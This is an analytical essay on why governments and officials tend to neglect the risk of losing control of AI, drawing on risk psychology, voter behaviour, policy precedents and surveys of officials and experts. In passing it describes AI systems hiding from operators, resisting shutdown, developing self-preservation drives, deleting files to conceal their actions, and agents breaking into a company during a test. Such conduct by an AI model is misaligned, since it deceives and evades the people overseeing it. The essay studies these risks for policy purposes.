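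When many systems interact, officials may have no single cause to point to. On 6 May 2010, leading American share indices fell and recovered within half an hour, briefly wiping out almost $1 trillion in value. Investigators traced the crash to one very large sell order and to trading algorithms that responded to it and to one another. Although no one appeared to have planned the crash, regulators approved new limits on sharp movements in individual shares five weeks later. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash through market manipulation. He later pleaded guilty, but his share of the responsibility remains in dispute. Regulators had acted years before anyone was charged, but they had just seen the danger.

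Gradual loss of influence fits premise 3 best. In the scenario Chin describes, companies replace more and more workers with AI systems because the systems are useful, until people have little control over the economy and some can't afford to live. Nobody has to intend that outcome, and each decision may benefit whoever makes it. The danger lacks all four of Gilbert's features, unless people come to see the loss of work as a moral offence. It also comes from within society, since customers and the officials who welcomed the growth would share responsibility with the companies.

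The claim in Premise 6 that loss of control lacks an enemy is therefore too broad. It fairly describes gradual loss of control, but is less accurate for a system that hides from its operators and resists attempts to stop it.

### Tool or agent

Whether people see a machine as an enemy depends partly on what kind of mind they think it has. For the 2007 paper *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had more than 2,000 people compare characters that included a baby, a frog, a robot and God. The answers varied along two dimensions, experience (the capacity to feel things such as pain and hunger) and agency (the capacity to plan and to control oneself). People thought the robot had almost no experience but moderate agency. They also thought characters with more agency would deserve more punishment for causing a death.

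The result for agency matters because the wish to blame seems to explain why people exaggerate deliberate harm. The survey suggests that people may blame an AI system, and so treat it as an enemy, if it appears to plan, even if they think it has no feelings. But the robot in the survey was a sociable laboratory machine and the question about punishment was hypothetical, so people might respond differently to software that had actually hurt someone.

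AI experts also disagree about whether AI is a tool or an agent. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academic researchers, and found two clusters of opinion. Those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could simply turn off a misbehaving system, and that others overstated catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Overall, 51 percent expected these drives to emerge, and 37 percent agreed that future systems would be tools without goals of their own.

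The safety researchers in Field's sample strongly disagreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, with an average agreement of 1.29 out of 5, compared with 2.93 for academics. But they made up only about 9 percent of the sample, or roughly ten people, and most of them came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. About one in ten of the experts Field contacted replied. The correlations also don't show whether seeing AI as an agent makes experts worry or whether experts who already worry come to describe it that way.

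Research on intention and mind perception suggests that people respond more strongly to intended harm, and that they see something like intention in a machine that appears to plan. If so, we can expect officials to become more alarmed as AI systems visibly act for themselves, even if the damage stays the same. For example, an agent that deletes a company's files because of a programming error would probably alarm them less than one that deletes the same files to hide what it has done. Researchers could test this by giving officials two accounts of one incident, identical except for whether they describe the system as malfunctioning or as pursuing a goal.

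More alarm would not necessarily produce better policy. An official who blames an AI system for harm may be less inclined to hold the company that built it responsible, although only the company can change how it builds and tests its systems. Officials could also turn to a more familiar enemy, a rival country, and worry more about which country owns a powerful system than about whether anyone can control it.

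### The ozone layer

Nobody meant to damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, but governments still agreed to limit the damage. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured the predicted loss. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cut production and use of the main CFCs by about half before the end of the century.

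A strict version of premise 3, that governments act only against enemies, is therefore false. A weaker version may still be true, because other features of the ozone problem could have led governments to act despite the lack of an enemy.

Sunstein argued in *Why the apathy on climate change?* that it was easier to draw public attention to ozone than to climate change because people feared a huge rise in skin cancer. They did not need to follow the chemistry, since they already knew that sunlight could cause the disease. Ronald Reagan, whose government supported the ozone treaty, had skin cancer removed from his nose in 1985 and again in 1987, though this does not show that his illness influenced its decision.

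Giving up CFCs was also manageable. Spray cans could use other propellants, and Americans could buy roll-on deodorant instead. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder, but in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. The company then supported international limits, which would also bind its foreign competitors. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments knew whose production to restrict.

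The role of the striking image is less certain. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, and NASA's satellite maps soon showed it as a dark patch covering the continent. People called it a hole, although the ozone had only thinned. The maps helped the public picture the loss, but the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that the delegates had set the Antarctic findings aside because scientists had not yet established the cause. The image may have done more to build support for the stricter limits of 1990, by which time scientists had linked the loss to CFCs.

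Like CFCs in the 1980s, the most capable AI systems come from a few companies that governments can identify. But loss of control is not linked to a familiar disease, and officials cannot tell companies to switch to a substitute, because no one has yet shown how to build an equally useful system that its operators can always stop.

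## Short political time horizons

Officials may leave a danger to their successors even if they believe in it and fear it. Premise 4 of the argument is that officials gain little from preventing a distant harm, because the benefit arrives after the next election or the end of their term.

A mayor might decide not to build a flood wall for several reasons. She may be impatient and care little about floods in twenty years' time, which researchers can test by offering politicians a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. She may care a great deal but expect to lose the next election if she raises taxes to pay for the wall. Or her voters may pay no attention to flood walls, so building one would win her nothing. Premise 4 is about the mayor's incentives, so it holds even if she is perfectly patient. The remedy also depends on the reason, because a longer term of office would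 help a mayor who fears the next election but do little for one whose voters never notice flood walls.

### The arithmetic of delay

A hazard with a constant 2 percent chance of striking each year has about an 8 percent chance of striking within a four-year term (1 − 0.98⁴) and about a 45 percent chance within thirty years (1 − 0.98³⁰). Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion, and spending $10 billion today would prevent it for thirty years. The expected loss within the term is about $8 billion, which is less than the cost of prevention. Over thirty years it is about $45 billion, even if the disaster can happen only once. An official who counts only her own term will wait, although the country would gain if she acted.

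Her successor will face the same 8 percent and the same bill. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) describes this pattern in nuclear weapons policy. Rendall thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is closer to one in a hundred than one in a million, so war is almost certain eventually if nothing changes. But nuclear states immediately enjoy the weapons' status and what many believe to be protection from conventional war, while most of the expected harm falls on later generations. Each generation may therefore gain by passing the problem on, until one suffers the war.

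Voters also can't see successful prevention. As in Posner's example of the politician who looks five years ahead, the term will probably pass without a disaster whether or not the official spends money on prevention. Voters who see four years without a disaster therefore learn almost nothing about whether the official did her job.

### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether American voters give credit for prevention. It compared county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness in the three years before each vote. Relief was mostly payments after a disaster, such as compensation for lost crops, while preparedness covered earlier work such as flood defences and planning for earthquakes. The analysis compared each county with itself over time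 and removed national swings, so neither a county's usual loyalties nor a popular president could explain the results.

Disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. In a county where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share rose by about 0.77 percentage points, and Healy and Malhotra estimated that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Federal spending also favored relief, which averaged $3.05 billion a year between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness.

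Yet preparedness spending saved more than it cost. Increasing it by 1 percent over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by an estimated 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million. Each extra dollar saved about $7.37 in that cycle alone. To include later cycles, the researchers assumed an interest rate of 4 percent a year and that projects lose 6 percent of their effectiveness a year. Savings then shrink by about a third with each four-year cycle and total about $15 per dollar spent. This is an average, and the researchers warn that the next dollar might save less if the government has already paid for the most urgent projects.

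These results support the claim that prevention earns no credit, but not premise 4's reason for it. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term. Relief in the final year before an election won about as many votes as relief over three years, so voters were not simply forgetting the early part of the term. Large preparedness projects earned no more credit than small ones. Voters did reward relief paid to individuals, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris, and only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals. If voters mainly reward money paid directly to them, giving officials longer terms would not make flood walls popular.

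Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied presidential and gubernatorial elections from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but responded far more strongly to how they handled it. Officials can therefore hope to stay in office after a flood by responding well, which weakens their incentive to prevent one. They can't count on a good response to the worst kinds of loss of control over AI, which might leave nobody to help.

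Even a catastrophe may hold voters' attention only briefly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but not enough to explain the drop.

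Weak evidence suggests that officials can make prevention popular. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percent better in those places than elsewhere, though other differences between the places could explain this. The next administration cancelled the programme in 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where the programme received some of the credit for limiting the damage.

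Healy and Malhotra also found that federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to 53 cents before the 2004 election. If grants to fire departments are included, most of them related to terrorism, preparedness spending doubled from $1.75 to $3.55. Including the grants barely changed the estimated effect on votes, so there is no sign that they were any more popular with voters than preparing for natural disasters. Short horizons cannot easily explain why officials preferred the grants, and the memory of 11 September and the presence of an enemy explain it better.

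Premise 4 has the same difficulty with AI. Nobody gets credit for an engineered epidemic that never happens, so short horizons should lead officials to neglect bioterrorism as well as loss of control. The premise fits cyberattack better, because attacks on computer networks happen all the time and an official who improves the defences may have results to point to before the next election.

### When prevention looks suspicious

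Voters may have good reason to withhold credit for prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which politicians know their own motives but fully rational voters do not. These voters are certain that politicians spend less on preventing disasters than would be good for voters, but they re-elect them at very high rates.

Spending on prevention can make voters suspect a politician of corruption. In an invented example, 20 of 100 mayors are corrupt and always build flood walls, because their friends win the contracts. The other 80 are honest and build only when the town needs a wall, which is half the time. Voters can see the wall but can't judge whether the town needs it. Sixty mayors build, and 20 of them are corrupt, so a voter who sees a wall going up should raise their estimate of the chance that the mayor is corrupt from 20 percent to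 33 percent. Honest mayors who foresee this will build fewer walls. If only 8 of them still build, 20 of the 28 builders are corrupt, and the chance rises to 71 percent. The towns end up with too few walls even though the voters have reasoned correctly.

Strict controls on AI could raise the same suspicion, since large companies may welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Evidence that the danger is real would not remove the suspicion, because a corrupt official could cite that evidence too.

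### What politicians think of voters

Politicians respond to what they believe about voters, and most believe voters are short-sighted. Between March 2022 and March 2023, political scientists surveyed 982 national and regional politicians in 11 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany and Israel, and about a thousand citizens in each country. Both groups rated voters on eight scales from 0 to 10, one of which ran from a short-term to a long-term focus. On average, the politicians placed voters more than a point closer to the short-term end than the citizens did. The politicians were also more likely to think that voters blame governments for events outside their control.

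When the researchers grouped people by their answers to all eight questions, 73 percent of the politicians but only about a third of the citizens held a broadly pessimistic theory, in which voters are short-sighted, poorly informed and loyal to groups and leaders rather than policies. On the one question about voters' knowledge, though, the politicians' answers were much like the citizens'.

The survey measured beliefs about voters, so it can't show who was right. The politicians may have learned from experience, or they may underrate their voters. An earlier study of Canadian local politicians found that those who thought voters focused on the short term were more likely to choose short-term solutions. This is only a correlation, and politicians who like quick results may find it convenient to believe that voters demand them.

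Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews argue from survey experiments that voters are less impatient than they seem, and that they discount future benefits mainly because they doubt the government will deliver them. If so, an official who made a believable promise of prevention would lose fewer votes than most politicians expect.

### Underdeterrence

Courts and elections restrain people by threatening to punish them later. Wiener uses the term "underdeterrence" for the failure of that threat in the worst catastrophes. If a disaster destroys the courts, the government and the electorate, nobody is left to punish the people who allowed it, so the threat cannot make them careful beforehand. Even an official who expected such a disaster next month would have no trial or lost election to fear, though he would have other reasons to prevent it, including his own survival.

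A milder form of the problem affects companies. A company worth $100 billion that could cause a trillion dollars of damage can pay for only a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak. Governments can respond by punishing carelessness before it does any harm. Under California's SB 53, a developer that fails to publish or follow its own safety plan faces a fine of up to $1 million, which is a small sum for the largest AI companies. But weak deterrence doesn't explain why governments put misuse first, because an engineered plague could also destroy the courts.

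### The Year 2000 problem

Governments spent heavily to prevent the Year 2000 computer problem, although no enemy was behind it and no earlier problem of its kind had come close to its scale. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 a computer might read the year as 1900. Engineers feared failures in banking, electricity supply and air traffic control. Bob Bemer, an American programmer, had warned about the problem in print in the 1970s, but most governments did little until the second half of the 1990s. Bill Clinton set up a council to direct the federal effort in February 1998, when the deadline was less than two years away and fell within his own term.

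Officials could also trace the Y2K fault, since an engineer could set a computer's clock forward and watch what happened. A few machines had already failed, and in 1997 a Michigan grocer sued over tills that crashed when customers used bank cards expiring in 2000. Stephen Horn, a Republican congressman, regularly published grades for each federal department's progress. A department that fell behind therefore looked bad before the deadline, and its head would have had little excuse afterwards.

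The federal government spent about $8.5 billion on the Y2K computer problem. The US Commerce Department put the cost to the whole country, including private companies, at about $100 billion, and worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion. In the end, little went wrong. One of the more serious failures was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

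People still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs were the reason so little went wrong. Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin point out that countries that spent much less also had few serious failures. Engineers who worked on the problem reply that they found and fixed many real faults, and that those countries depended less on computers and received repaired software from abroad. Both sides may be partly right, since a bank's central computer needed more attention than a school's desktop machines. Many people now remember Y2K as a false alarm, much as they remember the 2009 flu pandemic.

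Governments left the Year 2000 computer problem alone for two decades and acted once the date fell within current terms of office, as premise 4 predicts. The case counts against strict versions of premises 1 and 3, because officials acted without a remembered disaster or an enemy. But it was unusually easy, because everyone agreed on the date, engineers knew how to make the repairs, and companies wanted their own computers to keep working. Loss of control of AI has no agreed date, and no test for it is as simple as setting a computer's clock forward.

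### Forecasts that fall within a term

Premise 4 treats loss of control as distant, but some forecasts now place the systems that might cause it within current terms of office. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, saw a roughly 60 percent chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Both dates fall before the American president's term ends in January 2029.

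Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) when AI would outdo a highly skilled professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the prediction in July 2026 for the first general AI system was October 2032.

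These forecasts concern different achievements. A company could automate its own research many years before AI outdoes every lawyer and accountant, so Clark and the institute's experts could both be right. None of the forecasts gives a date for loss of control.

Disagreement about dates is not a good reason to ignore the early forecasts. Suppose an official thinks Clark's estimate has a one-in-four chance of being sound, and otherwise expects no such event before 2029. The chance of the event within the term is then 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 percent, almost twice the chance over the same term of the hazard that strikes in 2 percent of years.

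A disputed forecast date may move officials no more than a distant one. An official who waits can cite respectable experts, and if those experts are wrong, many colleagues will have made the same mistake. But an official who imposes costly controls will be alone in looking foolish if 2029 passes without incident. Waiting also seems likely to bring better information, though it may come too late to use. And because the earliest dates come largely from companies with products to sell, officials can dismiss them as advertising.

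Surveys about nuclear war suggest that people can expect a disaster soon and still not treat it as urgent. Rendall describes research from the 1980s in which 44 percent of students at the University of New Hampshire put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at 50 percent or more. Over half were involved in some social or political cause, but only 12 percent in anything directly related to nuclear war. When other researchers asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, they most often answered that it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment or inflation was a problem now.

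Short forecasts also make the benefits of AI seem closer. An official who believes that AI will transform the economy before 2029 can hope to claim credit for the growth, and so has a reason to speed it up. Short forecasts might therefore make the case for caution seem stronger to officials while also increasing the political reward for ignoring it.

### Institutions with longer horizons

Some governments have created institutions to look beyond the next election. Britain has published a national risk register since 2008. Civil servants estimate the likelihood and impact of a plausible worst case for each danger, so that ministers can compare floods with terrorist attacks. But the 2023 edition estimated likelihood over only the next two years for malicious attacks and the next five for everything else, and a British parliament can last up to five years.

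Listing a danger in Britain's risk register has not ensured that anyone prepares for it. The register ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest risks from the start, but Britain was still not ready for a pandemic in 2020. The people who compile the register are also influenced by the events they remember. Officials added volcanic ash to the government's risk assessment only after an eruption in Iceland closed much of Europe's airspace in April 2010.

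Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. The government sends it a report on long-term questions once each parliamentary term, and the committee replies. It seldom handles bills, so it is hard to name a law it has influenced. It may influence members who later become ministers, but that is even harder to measure.

A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and it created a commissioner to speak for future generations. The commissioner opposed a planned motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the first minister cancelled it. He cited the cost and the environmental damage, so he might have cancelled it without the law. Politicians can usually get rid of such an office if they find it inconvenient. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001 and let it lapse about five years later.

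There is better evidence for bodies that hold money and supplies. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency stores fuel, grain and medical goods, and a levy on energy pays for them, so ministers do not have to find the money in each year's budget. In March 2020, when much of Europe was running short of masks, the agency released masks it had stored, some of them years old. Finland built up these reserves because it remembered wartime shortages and feared the Soviet Union, so this institution was also a response to a precedent and an enemy.

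Britain's AI Security Institute has staff and money, but no statute protects it. Ministers changed its name and emphasis in 2025 without a vote in Parliament, and a later government could close it without one.

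## Whether officials judge risks as the public does

Most of the experiments behind premises 1 to 3 used students or members of the public, and premise 5 assumes that officials share their tendencies or answer to voters who do. When researchers have given politicians the same tests as other people, the politicians have generally done no better, even though they have staff to gather information, long practice at making decisions, and careers that may end if they choose badly.

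### Legislators in three countries

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to non-politicians. One task concerned sunk costs, which can't be recovered. Suppose a government has spent £50 million on a computer system that doesn't work. Whether to spend another £10 million should depend only on what the new money will achieve, but people often carry on because they have already spent so much. The politicians were more prone to this than the non-politicians.

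The politicians were also more inclined to stick with a policy when the researchers presented it as the existing one. In AI policy, this tendency, like omission bias, would favour leaving companies alone wherever they can already release models without a licence. But it would discourage new measures against both misuse and loss of control.

The politicians again differed from other people when choosing between present and future benefits. This does not necessarily mean they are more impatient, and premise 4 does not depend on how patient they are.

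The most detailed figures come from a test of framing, the effect of describing the same choice in different words. Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers* (2014) reports an early version of the result, from 154 members of parliament in the same three countries. They considered a disease that would kill 600 people. In one wording, they could save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving everyone. In the other, they could accept 400 deaths for certain or take a two-thirds chance that everyone would die. The options are the same in both wordings, and the gamble also saves 200 people on average. The table shows how many legislators took the gamble.

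| Country | Wording about deaths | Wording about lives saved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 82% | 40% | 42 points |
| Canada | 79% | 34% | 45 points |
| Israel | 68% | 53% | 15 points |

The researchers asked 515 Canadian citizens the same question, and their answers shifted in the same direction as the Canadian legislators' did, but by less. The Israeli difference may be due to chance, because if the researchers divided the 154 legislators evenly, only about 26 people saw each version in each country.

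Framing could matter for AI because a government can describe the same policy as a loss or a gain. An official who thinks of slowing down as a certain loss to China may prefer to gamble on speed. One who thinks of human control as something the country already has and could keep may be more cautious. But the experiment did not test choices about AI, and it does not explain why officials would treat misuse differently from loss of control.

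### Local politicians in the Netherlands and Denmark

Political scientists in the Netherlands tested 211 local politicians and 260 students for the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar type. The same habit led Tversky and Kahneman's participants to ignore how many engineers and lawyers there were. Two things together can never be more likely than one of them alone, but people often think they are if the combination makes a better story. In one scenario, some participants rated the chance that their town would make the national headlines in the next year, while others rated the chance that it would do so because of a terrorist attack on King's Day, a public holiday.

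The politicians made this kind of error in two of three scenarios. The researchers suspected that the error did not appear in the other scenario because of its design. In another test, the politicians paid too little attention to the scale of an event.

The political scientist Rose McDermott has argued that the same error leads people to give more weight to dangers with an obvious cause, such as biological warfare, than to accidents and mistakes with a less clear chain of events. If she is right, the representativeness heuristic could help explain why officials act on misuse first, even if memory and dread play no part.

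Politicians may also be harder to correct than other people. Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, asked 889 Danish city councillors and 2,109 other Danes which of two suppliers of care for the elderly performed better. One had satisfied 83.0 percent of its users and the other 74.7 percent, but participants saw only the raw numbers and had to work out the percentages. When the researchers called the suppliers A and B, participants' political views made little difference to their answers. When one supplier was municipal and the other private, both groups were more likely to answer wrongly if the correct answer contradicted their views on privatisation.

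The researchers asked some participants to justify their answers, which usually makes people less biased. It had that effect on the public, but the councillors relied even more on their existing views. A related experiment found that both groups put more effort into examining the information when they had to justify themselves, but the councillors apparently used that effort to defend what they already believed. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians have more reason than other people to stay consistent, because voters and rivals punish them for changing their minds.

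Other attempts at correction have worked better. Christensen and Moynihan cite a study in which discussion with colleagues reduced bias among policy experts at international organisations. In another, American state legislators who received letters about the political risks of making false statements were less likely to get a poor rating from fact-checkers.

The Danish result may apply only weakly to loss of control over AI, because few politicians have yet taken a public position they would need to defend. If loss of control becomes a party issue like privatisation, demanding that ministers justify their record may only make them stick to it more firmly.

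### What the experiments leave out

None of these results shows that officials judge a danger by how easily they remember cases of it, or that dread drives their demand for protection. The Dutch researchers included a test of availability in their survey, but their article on representativeness does not report the result. The American political scientist Kristina Miler asked congressional staff which of their constituents had an interest in particular issues. The groups that came to mind were disproportionately those that contacted the office or gave money. Her finding suggests that availability affects judgements in government, but she did not study how staff judge dangers.

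The claim that officials share the public's tendencies about risk is therefore an argument by analogy. Politicians show several other biases at least as strongly as the public does, so they probably share these tendencies too. The analogy is fairly good for availability, which seems to be a general feature of how people use memory. It is weaker for dread, because the experts in the psychometric studies judged risk by yearly deaths rather than by how dreadful a hazard seemed. The experiments on bias tested elected politicians, so the results may not hold for the civil servants who write most rules.

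The other half of premise 5, that officials answer to voters who have these tendencies, could be true even if every official reasoned perfectly. Evidence on whether officials have the tendencies themselves would be fairly easy to collect. Researchers could give legislators the list of causes of death from the 1978 study, or ask half of a group of civil servants to recall past AI failures before they estimate the chance of a future one.

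### What national security officials think about AI

Surveys can at least show whether officials believe people could lose control of AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security*. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

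The think tank sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Of those who completed the survey, 87 percent were current or former members of the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior staff of the National Security Council. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions, and everyone who finished it could receive $150.

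The sample probably exaggerates how worried officials are in general. Eighty-five percent of the participants worked on the risks or opportunities of AI, and people who find the subject far-fetched are less likely to choose such work or to spend most of an hour on a survey about it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that they may have recruited too many people who consider AI an important policy issue.

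Participants ranked the three greatest threats from AI to American national security. Misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, was in the top three for 72 percent, automated disinformation for 51 percent, and people gradually ceding decisions to AI systems for 39 percent. Of these leading answers, ceding decisions is the closest to loss of control, and even specialists chose it much less often than misuse, as we would expect from premise 6. But the question was about national security, and the job of people in that field is largely to watch for enemies.

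Other answers fit the psychological explanation less well. Participants' greatest concern about military uses of AI was that it would speed up decisions beyond commanders' ability to control them, which they ranked above the danger that an adversary's AI would erode American superiority. The 42 who answered a section on nuclear weapons most feared an accidental war caused by a false warning or a misreading, rather than a deliberate attack. These officials can evidently take a danger seriously without an enemy behind it. The nuclear case may be special, however, because they can recall several near misses caused by false alarms during the Cold War.

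Participants also estimated the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33 percent, so most participants thought this more likely not to happen, though 87 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 percent. Tkeshelashvili, in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (in Mauro, 2026), nevertheless describes the participants as "very confident" that it will happen.

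Losing control of AI need not lead to catastrophe. Only 26 percent of participants thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of human extinction within fifty years below 1 percent. Many must therefore expect that people would usually regain control or that the damage would be limited. Some may have been thinking of a single program that its operators temporarily could not stop.

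The most widely quoted result is that 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they thought society should accept. That figure covers only the 56 participants who gave definite answers to both questions, so it represents about 34 people, or 31 percent of the whole sample. It also includes people whose two answers fell in the same range. Only 45 percent of the 56, about 25 people, put the risk in a higher range than the one they thought society should accept.

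The survey's timing makes it useful for testing premise 1. It closed on 15 July, just before the public learned that AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, so the specialists who took part rated loss of control as a serious possibility without that incident to remember. They may have been thinking of smaller failures or of new models, since the survey began soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, but they did not need a disaster to take the danger seriously.

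### Experts and local officials

AI experts expect serious harm too, but their estimates are harder to interpret. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Over three rounds, they read one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers. On average, they estimated a 21.5 percent chance that "dangerous capabilities" would cause catastrophic harm within five years if organisations took no new precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The category includes both systems that deceive people or copy themselves and capabilities that a criminal could misuse, so the figure is not an estimate for loss of control alone.

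The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and the other six more than 5 percent. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 1 − (0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶), or about 89 percent. The risks overlap, so the combined chance should be lower. A financial loss of $100 billion is also far more likely than a million deaths. Considering each risk in detail may still have inflated the experts' estimates, as it did for Tetlock's forecasters.

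Local politicians in the United States became more worried about AI between 2022 and 2023, even though there had been no AI disaster. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, town and city officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who expected AI's overall effects up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans.

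The change fits the idea that people worry more easily about a technology once they have used it or heard a great deal about it, though Hatz and colleagues could not rule out other causes. The harms these officials expected most often were surveillance, misinformation and weaker data security, so their growing concern is not evidence that they feared losing control of AI. Fifty-two percent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years.

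### Briefing British legislators

ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, assumes that officials neglect loss of control mainly because nobody has explained it to them, so a briefing should help. Andrea (2026), writing for the group, describes an "awareness gap" in which most decision-makers do not know that superintelligence could cause human extinction. This differs from unfamiliarity in the psychometric sense, which can alarm people who know about a hazard and tends to make them want stricter regulation.

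ControlAI says its briefings have been very successful. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) reported that she had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians by mid-May 2025. The campaign said then that one in three had agreed to sign its statement on AI. Her later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians in person and the rest with their staff only, and puts the number of signatories at over 100. Andrea says the current success rate is about one in two.

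When García Martínez and her colleagues first showed the statement to people in Parliament, they heard that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 to 50 politicians had signed, supporters began to introduce colleagues and the campaign spread more easily. This suggests that some politicians had held back for fear of looking foolish, like Nathan and Hyams's interviewee who did not want to sound like a "doomsday prepper". A politician with that fear may already believe in the risk, and seeing that respected colleagues have signed may reassure her more than any argument about AI.

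An evaluation by lgonza and a co-writer compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose this conflict of interest, but the evaluation is still not independent. Their figures for ControlAI's campaign also come from its own reports and staff, so these figures do not confirm its claims.

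The evaluators compared ControlAI with Zero Hour, a climate campaign they consider its closest equivalent. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had gained 125 signatories in about sixteen months, or roughly 94 a year, with about three staff working on the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures. Zero Hour had gained the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. The evaluators concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient campaigns they had found. But Zero Hour asks politicians to support a specific bill, which is a bigger commitment than signing a general statement.

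The evaluators report more than 160 meetings, and a success rate of 48.5 percent for those with politicians who did not already support the campaign. Even if every meeting was with a different unconvinced politician, that rate would produce only about 78 of the 125 signatures. The others must have come from people who signed without a meeting or already supported the campaign, so those signatures are not evidence that a briefing changes minds.

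The success rate also doesn't show how a typical politician would respond. Politicians who reply to an unexpected invitation to discuss AI are likely to be more interested than those who ignore it, and some may agree to meet because they are already worried. The campaign did not record a comparable group's opinions before and after the briefings. It could have tested the briefings' effect by randomly choosing which politicians to invite first, then comparing what the two groups said and did over the following months.

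The statement's wording makes it easier to sign than its subject suggests. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which is true whether or not a signatory agrees with them. It also says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", so a signatory has to accept that superintelligence would be dangerous, but not that it is likely to arrive soon or that an AI system would escape human control. Finally, it asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, and many politicians would be content to remind a government of its promises.

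Signing is also easier than voting against one's party. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among its supporters, but he had left office before the campaign began and could no longer make policy himself when he signed. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 of the 650 members of the House of Commons had signed. Members of the Lords never face an election, yet they did not sign in much greater numbers. This is weak evidence that fear of voters does not stop politicians from signing, though voters would be unlikely to punish anyone for such a small step.

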